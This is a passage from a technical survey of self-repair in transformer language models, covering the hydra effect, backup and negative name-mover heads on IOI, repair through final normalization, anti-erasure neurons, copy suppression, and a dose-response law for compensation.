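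Patrawala and colleagues found that a layer opposed the previous layer's output more strongly when they scaled that output up and less strongly when they scaled it down. When they removed the output entirely, the next layer sometimes wrote in the missing direction instead, most clearly in the early layers. A single layer may therefore erase a signal when it is present and partly replace it when it is absent, but the researchers caution that such extreme interventions may trigger an unrelated kind of self-repair. Their effect is also strongest in the first two-thirds of the network and concerns everything a layer writes, whereas Chinchilla's erasure happens late and acts on the top token, so the two probably have different mechanisms.

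Compensation complicates automated circuit searches because it differs between layers. Suppose one layer has a direct effect of 2 and later layers restore 70% of it, while another has a direct effect of 1 and later layers restore 20%. Removing the first has a net effect of 0.6 and removing the second has a net effect of 0.8, so a search that ranks layers by ablation reverses the order of their direct effects. McGrath and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that compensation is usually incomplete, which leaves such a search with some signal. They leave open whether to attribute the effect to the original layer or its replacement, and suggest using the theory of actual causality to approach the question.

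### What the dropout test rules out

McGrath and colleagues conclude that their results disprove Wang and colleagues' guess about dropout, because the Chinchilla model compensated even though it was trained without dropout or stochastic depth, a related method that skips whole layers at random.

*The Hydra Effect* shows that a model can develop self-repair without dropout. It remains unclear whether dropout produced the backup heads in GPT-2 small, or whether dropout strengthens self-repair where it exists. To find out, one would have to train the same model with and without dropout and compare the effects of the same ablations.

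*Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) released suitable models, having trained BERT-base and two sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, with dropout rates of 0, 10% and 30%. In its editing tests, which used masked language models (the BERT type), the models trained without dropout were easier to edit. That would make sense if dropout spreads information over more of the network, but ease of editing is at best an indirect sign of redundancy.

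Patrawala and colleagues found neighbouring layers reversing each other in five model families but not in GPT-2 or Phi, and they tentatively link this difference to the dropout in both designs. If they are right, dropout may discourage erasure, one of the processes that produce self-repair, rather than encourage it. The evidence is thin because it comes from only two families, which differ from the other five in more than dropout.

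McGrath and colleagues also ask why a model would have this robustness, since nobody removes its layers in ordinary use and the spare capacity seems to waste parameters. They conjecture that training may occasionally break components, a "natural dropout" that would favor networks that can compensate. Rushing and Nanda later suggested that self-repair may instead be a by-product of how models build up predictions.

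### How far the result reaches

The experiment ablated whole layers, so the hydra's "heads" are attention layers, not individual attention heads. When layer 20 contributed more after an ablation, one of its heads may have taken over, or many may have changed slightly, some in opposite directions. The compensatory effect is the net sum of these changes, so it cannot distinguish the two cases.

A small net response can hide individual responses that matter. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed heads that retrieve the right name on IOI in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. The other attention heads' contributions rose by only 0.07 logits in total. But when they prevented selected heads from responding, the loss from the removal grew by about 0.30 logits, though part of that increase may come from effects further downstream.

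Measuring only the top token's logit also misses changes in the logits of competing tokens. An MLP layer that lowers the logit for "baseball" may lower the logit for "football" by the same amount, which would leave the difference between them unchanged. Restoring 70% of a logit is therefore not the same as restoring 70% of the model's ability to answer. McGrath and colleagues ask whether looking at more tokens would show that the erasing layers recalibrate the prediction.

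Another worry is that later layers may react to any large disturbance, whatever the missing layer was doing. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tests this in a vision model by comparing ablations with disturbances of the same size that are unrelated to what the removed block computed. Compensation in that model depended on the block's content, not on the size of the disturbance. The Chinchilla experiment had no such control, although the close fit between direct and compensatory effects at layer 23 also suggests that the response there depends on the layer's output.

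Finally, the 70% comes from one model and one kind of prompt. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order. When the direct contribution on IOI fell by 0.5 logits, the 410-million-parameter model compensated for slightly more than the whole loss, while the 12-billion-parameter model compensated for only about a quarter. In a similar test, the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the closest in size to McGrath and colleagues' Chinchilla, recovered about a third. The two studies differ in task, in ablation method and in whether they removed heads or layers, so there are several possible explanations for the gap between a third and 70%. But a researcher who wants to correct an ablation result for self-repair can't assume that the Chinchilla figure applies.

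## Single-head ablation on ordinary text

Factual recall and IOI are narrow tasks, and ablating a whole layer removes a lot at once. Rushing and Nanda instead ablated attention heads one at a time on ordinary text from the Pile, the large dataset used to train the Pythia models. They used a million tokens for Pythia and for GPT-2 small and medium, and fewer for other models such as Llama-7B.

At each position, they measured each head's direct effect on the token that actually came next. They then resample-ablated the head and calculated its self-repair from the change in that token's logit. (They measured logits relative to the vocabulary's average, because adding the same amount to every logit changes no probabilities.)

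### Common, partial and uneven

For many heads in Pythia-1B, ablating the head lowered the logit by less than the head's direct effect. Any one head matters on only a small share of tokens, so Rushing and Nanda also averaged each head's self-repair over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. On those tokens, many later-layer heads showed self-repair across several model families and sizes.

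The repair was usually partial, so removing a head still lowered the logit a little. Like McGrath and colleagues, Rushing and Nanda find this somewhat reassuring for circuit searches, because a few components matter far more than the rest and would stand out even if repair hid a good part of their effect. A search may still wrongly include or exclude borderline components.

Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. Two of the heads looked repaired on average, but the amount of repair varied enormously from token to token. Sometimes the repair was larger than the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. For the other two heads, the direct effect did not predict how much the logit would change. One of these often had a large direct effect, which suggests that the model may compensate for its loss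 almost completely.

McGrath and colleagues had found a similarly poor correlation when they ablated layers. Rushing and Nanda found single heads just as unpredictable, although they had suspected that the correlation was poor because removing a whole layer is too drastic. They identified two causes of self-repair, one in the final normalization and one in the MLP neurons, and concluded that it probably has no single mechanism. Ahmad and colleagues have since argued that one rule accounts for the noise.

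### Repair by normalization

Even heads in the last layer showed self-repair. In the Pythia models, the attention heads and the MLP of a layer read the residual stream in parallel, so only the final normalization can respond to the ablation of a last-layer head.

Let $r$ be the final residual stream, $S$ the number that the normalization divides it by, and $w$ the row of the final matrix for the right token. Leaving out constants, the logit is

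$$\text{logit} = \frac{w \cdot r}{S}$$

Ablating a last-layer head changes the stream by some vector $\Delta h$ and the divisor to $S'$. The new logit is

$$\text{logit}' = \frac{w \cdot (r + \Delta h)}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'}\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}} = w \cdot \Delta h / S$ is the change in the head's direct effect, measured with the original divisor. Subtracting the old logit gives

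$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

The first term is the source of the repair. If the ablation makes the stream shorter, the divisor shrinks and everything that remains in the stream counts for slightly more. Suppose that the right token has a logit of 15 and that the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5:

| $S/S'$ | Change from rescaling the old logit | Change from losing the head | Total change | Self-repair |
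|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | −0.30 | −0.49 | −0.79 | −0.29 |
| 1.00 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 1.02 | +0.30 | −0.51 | −0.21 | 0.29 |
| 1.04 | +0.60 | −0.52 | +0.08 | 0.58 |

With a logit of 15 and a ratio of 1.02, the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output in response. With a ratio of 1.04, it rises. The rescaling term depends on the whole logit, not the head's share, so it can easily exceed a small contribution. At a ratio of 1.02, removing any head with a direct effect below about 0.29 would raise this logit. This may account for some of the variation between tokens, since a head can make the same contribution to two tokens with very different logits.

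The ratio is usually above one because of how the head's output lines up with the rest of the stream. The divisor is proportional to the stream's length. If $h$ is the head's output and $q$ is everything else, the squared length is

$$|q + h|^2 = |q|^2 + 2\,q \cdot h + |h|^2$$

When a head strongly promotes the right token, other components are probably promoting it too, so $q \cdot h$ tends to be positive. Zero ablation removes both of the last two terms. Resample ablation inserts another output of the head, which has a similar length but probably doesn't line up with $q$, so it removes the middle term and roughly preserves the last one. Mean ablation should fall in between, because an average of many different vectors is usually shorter than they are.

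Rushing and Nanda compared ablation methods on head 11.2 of Pythia-160M, which they chose because it shows the effect well. On the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest, $S/S'$ exceeded one for 90.66% of tokens with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another last-layer head in the same model, zero ablation sometimes raised the right token's logit even where the head had been raising it. The methods don't always differ this much. For one head in GPT-2 small, all three changed the divisor by similar amounts.

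Normalization repairs a single logit much more than it repairs a logit difference, because it scales up the competing tokens as well. Between two tokens, the gain is only

$$\left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)(\text{logit}_a - \text{logit}_b)$$

On an average IOI prompt, where the two names are 3.56 logits apart, a ratio of 1.02 would add only 0.07 to the difference. Multiplying every logit by the same factor also leaves their order unchanged, so a ratio above 1 makes the top token more probable but doesn't correct a wrong prediction.

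### How much repair comes from normalization

To estimate how much normalization contributes to self-repair across models, Rushing and Nanda subtracted the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP layers from the total self-repair. The remainder, which they attributed to normalization, averaged around 30% of the ablated head's direct effect in many layers.

Rushing and Nanda present the 30% figure as a sign that the effect is real, not as a precise measurement. It covers only the tokens on which each head contributes most. On some tokens the repair is many times larger than the direct effect, so they also capped each token's percentage at 0 and 100 before averaging. The cap changes the average, since two tokens at −40% and +40% average to 0% without it and 20% with it. Rushing and Nanda point out that the figure could partly mean that normalization outweighs the head's whole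 contribution in 30% of cases. The paper sometimes calls the 30% a share of self-repair, but the calculation divides by the head's direct effect.

Later experiments suggest that normalization does not explain the backup heads. Gong and colleagues repeated their ablations on IOI with all the normalization divisors frozen at their original values. When the name movers were ablated, the effect of the known backup heads still grew about 80% as much as it had without freezing. The average growth for other heads fell below zero, so freezing the divisors made the backups easier to pick out.

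Ahmad and colleagues attribute even less to normalization, at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. But they intervened differently, giving one or two neurons the values those neurons take on a prompt with the opposite answer. This swap doesn't necessarily reduce the norm of the residual stream, so the 4.5% does not contradict the 30%.

The amount of self-repair measured also depends on how the direct effect is defined. The usual calculation holds the final normalization's divisor fixed. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared this with subtracting a head's output from the final stream and letting the normalization adjust. In GPT-2 small, the two results differed by an average of 49% of the size of the effect. Under the second definition, the head in the example above has a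 direct effect of 0.21 instead of 0.5, so the example shows no self-repair.

Baroni and colleagues also fine-tuned the GPT-2 models to work without normalization, which made their predictions slightly worse. In the resulting version of GPT-2 small, the two definitions agree exactly. The researchers did not test these models for self-repair. Any self-repair in them could not come from normalization, so repeating the single-head ablations on them would be a good way to measure the other causes.

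### Neurons that erase less

The other cause that Rushing and Nanda identified is the counterweight arrangement described earlier, which they call anti-erasure. A later component counteracts an earlier one, so removing the earlier one also removes that counteraction. McGrath and colleagues had seen this in entire MLP layers, and Rushing and Nanda looked for the neurons responsible.

They first ablated head 10.11 of Pythia-160M, just before the last MLP layer, and selected the tokens for which that layer compensated most. On each token, they found the neuron that did most to restore the correct token's logit. In most cases, this neuron had been lowering that logit and lowered it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole nearly always raised the logit, so its total effect alone would not have revealed the neurons that lowered it.

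They then ablated one head in each of four models and ranked the neurons of the last MLP layer by how much of the lost contribution each restored. In Llama-7B, the top neuron, out of 11,008 in the layer, restored at least 10% of the direct effect of head 30.8 on more than 40% of the tokens they examined.

Changes in the top few neurons often added up to nearly all of the layer's repair. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 60% of the neurons hardly changed, while the other 40% changed by small amounts that largely cancelled out. In Llama-7B, only the top-ranked neuron typically opposed the answer before the ablation, so anti-erasure doesn't explain what the other high-ranking neurons did.

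Choosing neurons by how much they repair may also exaggerate the pattern. Even if an ablation only scrambled the neurons' activity, those whose contributions rose most would tend to be those that started out most negative. A comparison with an unrelated disturbance of the same size, as in the MambaVision study, would show how much of the pattern remains after accounting for this effect.

The repairing neurons also vary between prompts. Rushing and Nanda took the tokens where ablating head 10.11 triggered the most repair and, for each token, listed the ten neurons that restored the most. No neuron was in the top ten for more than 16% of these tokens. They suggest a link with suppression neurons, each of which lowers the scores of a group of related tokens. Such a neuron could contribute to the repair only when the correct token belonged to its group.

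Anti-erasure is hard to include in a circuit because, on ordinary text, there may be no fixed list of neurons to add, even for a single ablated head. On IOI, by contrast, a researcher can add the eight backup heads to the diagram.

### Why self-repair arises

Dropout, which Wang and colleagues suspected as the cause, can't fully explain self-repair, because Chinchilla was trained without it and still compensates for ablation. Three other explanations are that components sometimes fail during training, that layers successively refine a prediction, and that ablation itself produces misleading side effects. These explanations are compatible, and different cases of self-repair may have different causes.

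#### Components that fail during training

Besides the "natural dropout" described earlier, McGrath and colleagues mention superposition as a possible cause. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Neither idea seems to have been tested directly.

Some evidence shows that components lose their roles during training. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tracked the attention heads that matter most for grammatical agreement in several training runs of Pythia-410M. The top three heads changed in every run. In a few runs of the Pythia models, training had a setback, and the agreement mechanism then spread over more neurons again. Natural dropout would require this kind of instability, but these results don't show that it favoured networks with backups. A role may also pass gradually from one head to another without a sudden failure.

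Some robustness to damage can appear in a model without deliberate training for it. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers only on clean number sequences. The models could still often predict the next number when some of the earlier ones were missing or wrong. Garg and Beck distinguish this from self-repair because the damage is to the input. Their result also leaves open whether components broke during training.

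At least some compensation develops before instruction tuning. Ahmad and colleagues found that the same neurons responded in the original and instruction-tuned versions of the four models they studied. In three of the models, the original version had the larger response relative to the size of the loss. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the neurons restored 22–27% of the loss before tuning and 9–10% after.

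#### Layers that refine a prediction

Rushing and Nanda instead favour the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream holds a rough guess at the next token, and each layer adjusts it to reduce the remaining error. Several heads may be able to do the same job, such as copying a name. Normally the earliest one does it, and its output keeps the later ones from doing it again. If an ablation removes that output, the next capable head would do the job, so self-repair would need no special mechanism.

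Researchers tested for this kind of feedback by adding a head's own output to the residual stream that the head reads. Head 21.1 of GPT-2 medium wrote less towards the correct token as they added more of its output. This would be expected if the output signals that a task is already done. Some other heads wrote more when given their own output, and others showed a mix of both responses, which is harder to explain this way.

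They also replaced the residual stream input to GPT-2 small's backup heads with the input to its name movers. The backups began to copy names, which suggests that the information that activates the name movers can activate them too. This evidence is weaker than it appears because the replacement also erases everything that the layers in between wrote. It is effectively a large ablation that includes the name movers, so the backups would be expected to take over anyway.

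Work on IOI during training gives some idea of how such corrections develop. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) found that Pythia models prefer the wrong name early in training. After 2,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter model preferred the right name on only 32% of prompts. Some of its heads were already copying the repeated name, and replacing their outputs with averages improved the logit difference. The head that suppresses this name in the finished model was still almost inactive, with less than 1% of its attention on the name's second mention. It became active as the model recovered.

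When Dahiya and Blondin transplanted the fully trained suppressing head into early versions of three models, the transplant produced 35–68% of the improvement that the rest of training would bring. So one component can learn to oppose another because the other makes mistakes, even when no component is broken. If many components learn to correct others this way, anti-erasure follows, since a correction shrinks when there is less to correct. This evidence is indirect, because the head lowers the wrong name's score, whereas anti-erasure requires components that lower the right one's.

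The main evidence against iterative inference is that some heads appear to have no substitutes. Rushing and Nanda observed informally that ablating previous-token heads and induction heads does not seem to trigger self-repair. They suggest that the model always relies on these heads because their work is so basic. They also doubt that later layers could easily repeat a mechanism that spans several layers, such as the one involving the S-inhibition heads.

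Rushing and Nanda's measure could miss self-repair of previous-token heads. It tracks the repair of direct effects, but a previous-token head mainly writes information for later heads to use. If another head supplied that information instead, there might be little direct effect to restore.

Gong and colleagues used a more suitable test. They removed a group of heads, then held one remaining head at a time at its original output to see whether performance fell further. Any further drop measured the repair that head would have provided. They did this for name movers and S-inhibition heads on IOI, and for induction and duplicate-token heads on repeated random text. They had also designed a score to find backup heads, which correlated positively with the measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, though the average rank correlation was only 0.12. This is a reason to doubt that induction heads have no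 backups, but a weak correlation doesn't establish how much repair they receive.

#### Side effects of unnatural activations

An ablation can put a model into a state that no prompt would produce. The model was not trained to handle such states, so some self-repair may be an artifact of the experiment. Normalization is the clearest example. It restores part of the logit only because removing a head happens to reduce the norm of the residual stream, and the amount restored depends on the ablation method.

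But side effects of this kind are unlikely to explain all of the compensation. The backup heads on IOI keep most of their response when the divisors are frozen. Ahmad and colleagues also observed compensation when they kept the altered neurons within the range seen on ordinary prompts. Even then, the altered values didn't match the rest of the prompt, so the model's overall state may still have been unusual.

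Rushing and Nanda recommend keeping interventions closer to the model's normal behaviour. Researchers can avoid zero ablation, freeze the normalization while they ablate, or use path patching to change only selected routes through the network instead of a component's entire output.

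## Heads and neurons that stop opposing the answer

Rushing and Nanda's anti-erasure neurons seem to help after an ablation because they lower the right token's score less than before. The best-understood component that behaves this way is head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers that lower the score of "Mary" on IOI. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied the head on ordinary web text, where it improves the model's predictions on average.

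### Copy suppression

They describe the head's work in three steps, with the unfinished saying "All's fair in love and" as their example:

1. Earlier components predict a token that already appears in the text, in this case a second "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends back to the first "love".
3. It lowers the score of "love", which leaves more probability for other continuations, such as "war".

On IOI, the earlier components are the name movers and the token is "Mary". This prediction is correct, so suppressing it does harm. In ordinary text, a model given "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess" may predict "Adobe" again, and suppressing that helps it predict "passwords". McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of completions on which the head mattered most, which account for half of its benefit to the model. They could see all three steps in 80% of the sample.

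They also found the second and third steps in the head's weights. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated what the head would write if it attended only to that token. In 84.7% of cases, the token itself was among the ten whose scores fell most. Many of the exceptions were words like "of" and "the", whose earlier appearance is little reason to copy them.

To study attention, the researchers gave the head an input that predicts a single token and calculated which token in the text it would attend to most. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, that was the predicted token. The match was much weaker when they replaced the prediction with the model's usual representation of a token it has read. This suggests that the head does not simply match similar vectors, which was a possible explanation because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to encode tokens and to score them at the output.

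The 76.9% in the paper's abstract comes from deleting everything the head does except copy suppression. At each position, the researchers kept only what the head reads from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and of that, only the part that lowers the score of the token being read. They measured how far this moved the model's predictions using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The predictions moved 23.1% as far as they did when the researchers mean-ablated the head's whole direct effect, so copy suppression explains the other 76.9%.

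The percentage depends on the measure. Copy suppression explains only 45% of the effect when the measure is how much the loss on each token changes, in either direction. The test also makes a high score easier to reach, because it keeps the head's real attention to the selected tokens without explaining how strong that attention is. When McDougall and colleagues recalculated the attention from the predicted tokens alone, they recovered 25% of the effect. Allowing for related words and fitting a correction for each token raised this to 61%. In *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a forum post about the work, they say the project's main limitation is their limited understanding of what drives the head's attention.

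A head that suppresses copying can look helpful or harmful depending on the prompt, because it pushes towards the truth when the prompt contains a falsehood but towards the wrong name on IOI. Campregher and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, examined heads that seem to favour true facts over false statements in the prompt. They concluded that these heads suppress copying in general, since strengthening them can also lower the score of a correct fact.

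It is less clear why these heads form. One explanation McDougall and colleagues consider is that they restrain earlier heads that copy too readily. Another is that they keep the model from being overconfident, which is close to Wang and colleagues' guess about hedging. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 did change GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident, but the head's effect on confidence could be a side effect of restraining copying.

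The Pythia training runs that Dahiya and Blondin studied fit the copying explanation, because the copying heads did harm before the suppressing head became active. The model also went through a period of preferring the wrong name in all nine further runs they checked, which varied the random seed, the data order or the starting weights. However, their suppressing head makes the repeated name less likely, so it may work differently from head 10.7.

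### What happens when the name movers go

Head 10.7 attends to "Mary" because the name movers have already predicted "Mary". To test this, McDougall and colleagues replaced only the input that the negative heads get from the name movers, using outputs from prompts with three unrelated names. Head 10.7's attention to "Mary" was then only 0.08 greater than its attention to "John". For head 11.10, the other negative name mover, the difference was 0.0006. Without the name movers, these heads therefore attend less selectively to "Mary" and lower its score less.

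To find out how much self-repair this accounts for, the researchers ablated the name movers and compared each later head's direct contribution to the logit difference before and after. If head $c$ contributes $x_c$ before and $y_c$ after, its share of the self-repair is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

The two negative heads together had a 39% share. The denominator is a net sum, so any heads whose contributions fell reduce it and make the other heads' shares look larger.

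Most of the rest came from backup heads, which respond to the name movers in the opposite way:

| Heads | While the name movers predict "Mary" | Effect of attending to "Mary" | After the name movers are removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Attend to "Mary" more | Lowers her score | Attend less, so lower her score less |
| Backup | Attend to "Mary" less | Raises her score | Attend more, so raise her score more |

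Either response raises the logit difference, so the model's final output cannot show which one occurred.

The negative and backup heads also seem to depend on different parts of the name movers' output. One part is the vector that directly raises the score of "Mary". When McDougall and colleagues added more of this vector to the negative heads' input, those heads attended to "Mary" more. But removing it from the name movers' output hardly affected most backup heads, so something else in that output must keep them from attending to "Mary". Even for head 10.7, the rest of the output mattered slightly more than this vector, a result that the simple account of copy suppression does not explain.

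The negative heads can also back each other up, in which case self-repair restores the opposition to an answer. Once head 10.7 has lowered a token's score, head 11.10 has less of the prediction left to suppress. Ablating head 10.7 therefore often makes head 11.10 suppress the token more.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general works like the response of head 10.7. On their account, later components already respond to a signal in the intact model, and an ablation only reveals that response. An ordinary ablation can't test this because it compares only the states with and without the signal. A component that switches on when the signal disappears can produce the same two measurements as one that responds gradually all along.

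Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of the signal to see the states in between. They gave four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) short statements and asked whether each was true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed in one detail. For each model, they kept the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, between 478 and 598 pairs, and measured the logits of the right verdict minus those of the wrong one.

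Ahmad and colleagues worked with parts of the model smaller than heads or layers, which they call directions. A direction, such as a single neuron, always writes the same vector, and only the vector's strength varies. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for a little over half of the preference for the right verdict.

Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The midpoint, 3, carries no information about which statement the model is reading. The dose $\lambda$ measures where a replacement value $v$ lies relative to this midpoint:

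$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint and $\Delta$ is the partner's activation minus the statement's own. A dose of +1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the signal, and −1 inverts it by inserting the partner's value. For the example pair, some replacement values give these doses:

| Replacement value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
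| 4 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 (an average over the dataset) | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 |
| 0 | −3 | +3 |

In this example, zero ablation triples the signal on the false statement and inverts it at three times its usual strength on the true one, although it is meant to remove the signal from both. Mean ablation comes closer to removing it, but the dose still varies from pair to pair. If the two activations were 3.2 and 2.8, the same average of 2.5 would give a dose of −2.5 on the true statement. In the actual models, some mean ablations gave doses as large as 5.1 in magnitude.

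Resample ablation is even more erratic. A replacement from another true statement barely changes the signal, while one from a false statement inverts it. With a balanced set of replacements, the signal is multiplied by roughly +1 or −1 with about equal probability.

Ahmad and colleagues think this explains why self-repair looked so noisy to Rushing and Nanda. The explanation is plausible for a true/false task, but Rushing and Nanda used ordinary text, where a token has no obvious partner to define a dose. Ahmad and colleagues did not rerun those experiments.

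### A linear response that looks like a backup

For each dose, the researchers measured how much a later direction contributed to the right verdict. They swapped its activation for the one it has on the partner statement, with the core at the same dose there too, and recorded how much of the preference for the right verdict was lost. They found that the contribution was close to

$$\text{contribution} = \text{own} + \text{gain} \times \lambda$$

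The gain is how strongly the direction responds to the core's signal. A direction with a negative gain is called a counterweight, and one with a positive gain is called a relay. The own term is what the direction contributes when the core's signal is absent.

Suppose a direction has an own term of 0.5 and a gain of −0.5. It contributes nothing in the intact model and 0.5 once the signal is gone, just like a dormant backup that switches on. The table compares it with a component that really does switch on, at any dose below +0.25:

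| Dose | Linear response | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (intact) | 0 | 0 |
| +0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0 (signal removed) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| −1 (signal inverted) | 1 | 0.5 |

The intermediate and inverted doses distinguish the linear backup from the switch. A small change near the intact state would also distinguish them, since weakening the signal to +0.9 produces a response of 0.05 from the linear backup and none from the switch. A sensitive enough test could therefore find the linear backup in an almost intact model, but it would not detect the switch until the signal fell below the switch's threshold.

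A component with a linear response can still be a backup. In the earlier toy example, component B went from 0 to 2.7 when A was removed, so if its response is linear, its own term is 2.7 and its gain is −2.7. Component N went from −2.1 to 0 when P was removed, so its own term is 0 and its gain is −2.1. Both have negative gains and count as counterweights in Ahmad and colleagues' sense, but only B supports the answer once the signal is gone. Their term "counterweight" therefore covers more than components that oppose the answer in the intact model.

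Their fits include examples of both kinds. The contributions below are in logits. With the signal removed, a direction's contribution is its own term.

| Direction | Own | Gain | Intact | Signal inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, neuron 13033 in layer 27 | −1.79 | −1.16 | −2.95 | −0.63 |
| Gemma, neuron 7088 in layer 38 | −0.20 | −0.65 | −0.85 | +0.46 |
| Mistral, neuron 4907 in layer 24 | +0.095 | −0.093 | 0.00 | +0.19 |
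| Qwen, neuron 15192 in layer 27 (a relay) | +0.15 | +0.05 | +0.20 | +0.10 |

The Qwen counterweight opposes the right verdict throughout, but less strongly as the signal weakens. The Mistral neuron is a real instance of the worked example, since it contributes almost nothing in the intact model but supports the verdict when the core's signal is absent.

Of the 52 counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues list, 33 have negative own terms, so they appear to help when the signal is removed only because they oppose the verdict less. The other 19 have positive own terms and would support the verdict, though most of their contributions are tiny. Reduced opposition therefore describes the largest effects they found well, but it doesn't describe every counterweight.

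These effects can be large. When the researchers inverted the core's signal in Gemma, the neuron in the table restored 17% of the lost preference on true statements and 25% on false ones.

### How good the evidence for a line is

Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 directions that come after the core and report that 68 follow the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. They counted a direction as following the law if its gain was reliably different from zero. This shows that the direction responds to the core, but not that the response is linear. Of the other 13, seven had gains close to zero and six narrowly missed the threshold.

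Predicting new measurements is a better test of the line. The researchers fitted each line to doses of +1, 0 and −1, then measured the contributions at +0.5 and −0.5. The typical error was 9% of the direction's range. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance in the new measurements, depending on the model. This accuracy required separate own terms for true and false statements. With a single own term, the predictions for Mistral were worse than guessing each direction's average.

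A line would usually have fit a sharp switch less well. A line fitted to the switch in the example above at the same three doses misses the value at +0.5 by 42% of the switch's range. A smooth curve is harder to rule out, because when Ahmad and colleagues drew a quadratic through the three fitted points, its squared error was about a sixth of the line's. They say their test shows a smooth response and does not favour a line over other smooth shapes.

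These measurements are also averages over hundreds of statements. A direction might switch on abruptly for each statement but at different doses, and the average response could still be almost straight. Ruling that out would require plotting the response separately for individual statements.

The models' weights give some independent evidence that the gain reflects the trained network and is not created by the experiment. Ahmad and colleagues calculated how closely the vector that the core writes matches what each later direction reads. This match correlated with the size of the gain in all four models, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82. But it does not predict whether the gain is positive or negative, and it correlates about as well with the direction's total contribution in the intact model, so it is not specific to the gain.

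### The IOI heads again

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the ten IOI circuit heads in the last two layers of GPT-2 small. They swapped the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 between prompts in which the two names trade places.

| Head | Role on IOI | Gain | Follows the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | Yes |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 | Yes |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 | Yes |
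| 11.6 | Backup | −0.058 | Yes |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Yes |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | No (curved) |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.6 | Backup | −0.012 | No (flat) |
| 10.1 | Backup | −0.004 | No (flat) |

(They class head 11.6 as a backup, although it is not among the eight described earlier.)

All seven heads that follow the law are counterweights, and head 10.7 has by far the largest gain. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the backup behaviour on IOI comes from a response that was already active in the intact model. For head 10.7, this agrees with the work on copy suppression.

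The backup heads would also have a negative gain if the name movers kept them from attending to "Mary", so a negative gain doesn't show that they oppose "Mary" in the intact model. Head 11.2 probably does, since it copies "John" there. Head 10.10 already acts like a weak name mover in the intact model, so the name movers seem to limit how much it helps. The fits do suggest that these heads respond gradually. Whether this counts as recruitment depends partly on how the word is defined, because a head can respond to the name movers all along and still contribute much more once they are gone.

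The size of a head's gain correlated with how well the name movers' output matched the weights that determine what the head looks for (a rank correlation of 0.82), but not with how well it matched the weights that determine what the head copies. This is consistent with the finding in *Copy Suppression* that name movers affect later heads by changing where those heads attend.

The response of head 11.10 is probably curved because part of the name movers' influence on it passes through head 10.7. When Ahmad and colleagues controlled head 10.7 along with the name movers, the response of head 11.10 became nearly straight, and its gain almost quadrupled. So whether a component appears to follow the law can depend on which other components the experimenter controls.

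The flat responses are harder to reconcile with earlier work. Gong and colleagues found that head 10.6 tripled its direct contribution when they removed the name movers, but the head hardly responded to the swaps. This may be because a swap moves a head's output vector only between its values on the two prompts, while the zero ablation that Gong and colleagues used also removes whatever the two outputs have in common. If head 10.6 responds to that shared part, changing the dose would not make it respond. The results also depend on how the contributions are calculated. When Ahmad and colleagues calculated them as they had in the larger models, all ten heads had reliable gains, but the predictions were less accurate.

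### Where the law may not apply

The law holds only for doses between −1 and +1. Beyond full inversion, most responses level off, and only 10 of the 68 directions still follow their lines. Ordinary ablations often fall outside this range, as mean ablation of name mover 9.6 did on 40% of the IOI pairs. The dose axis can still show where such an ablation lands, but the formula does not reliably predict its effect.

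The choice of directions also limits the result for the larger models. Ahmad and colleagues picked directions whose weights strongly raise or lower the scores of words related to truth and falsity, such as "true" or "fake". The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays applies only to that selection, which may have missed backups that affect the verdict less directly. They also tested one kind of question and looked only at the word that gives the verdict, so the results may not carry over to longer answers or other tasks.

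Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that a component could have almost no response in the intact model and become active only after an ablation. Their law would not describe such a component, and their results do not rule one out.

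## Finding dormant backups by conditional co-ablation

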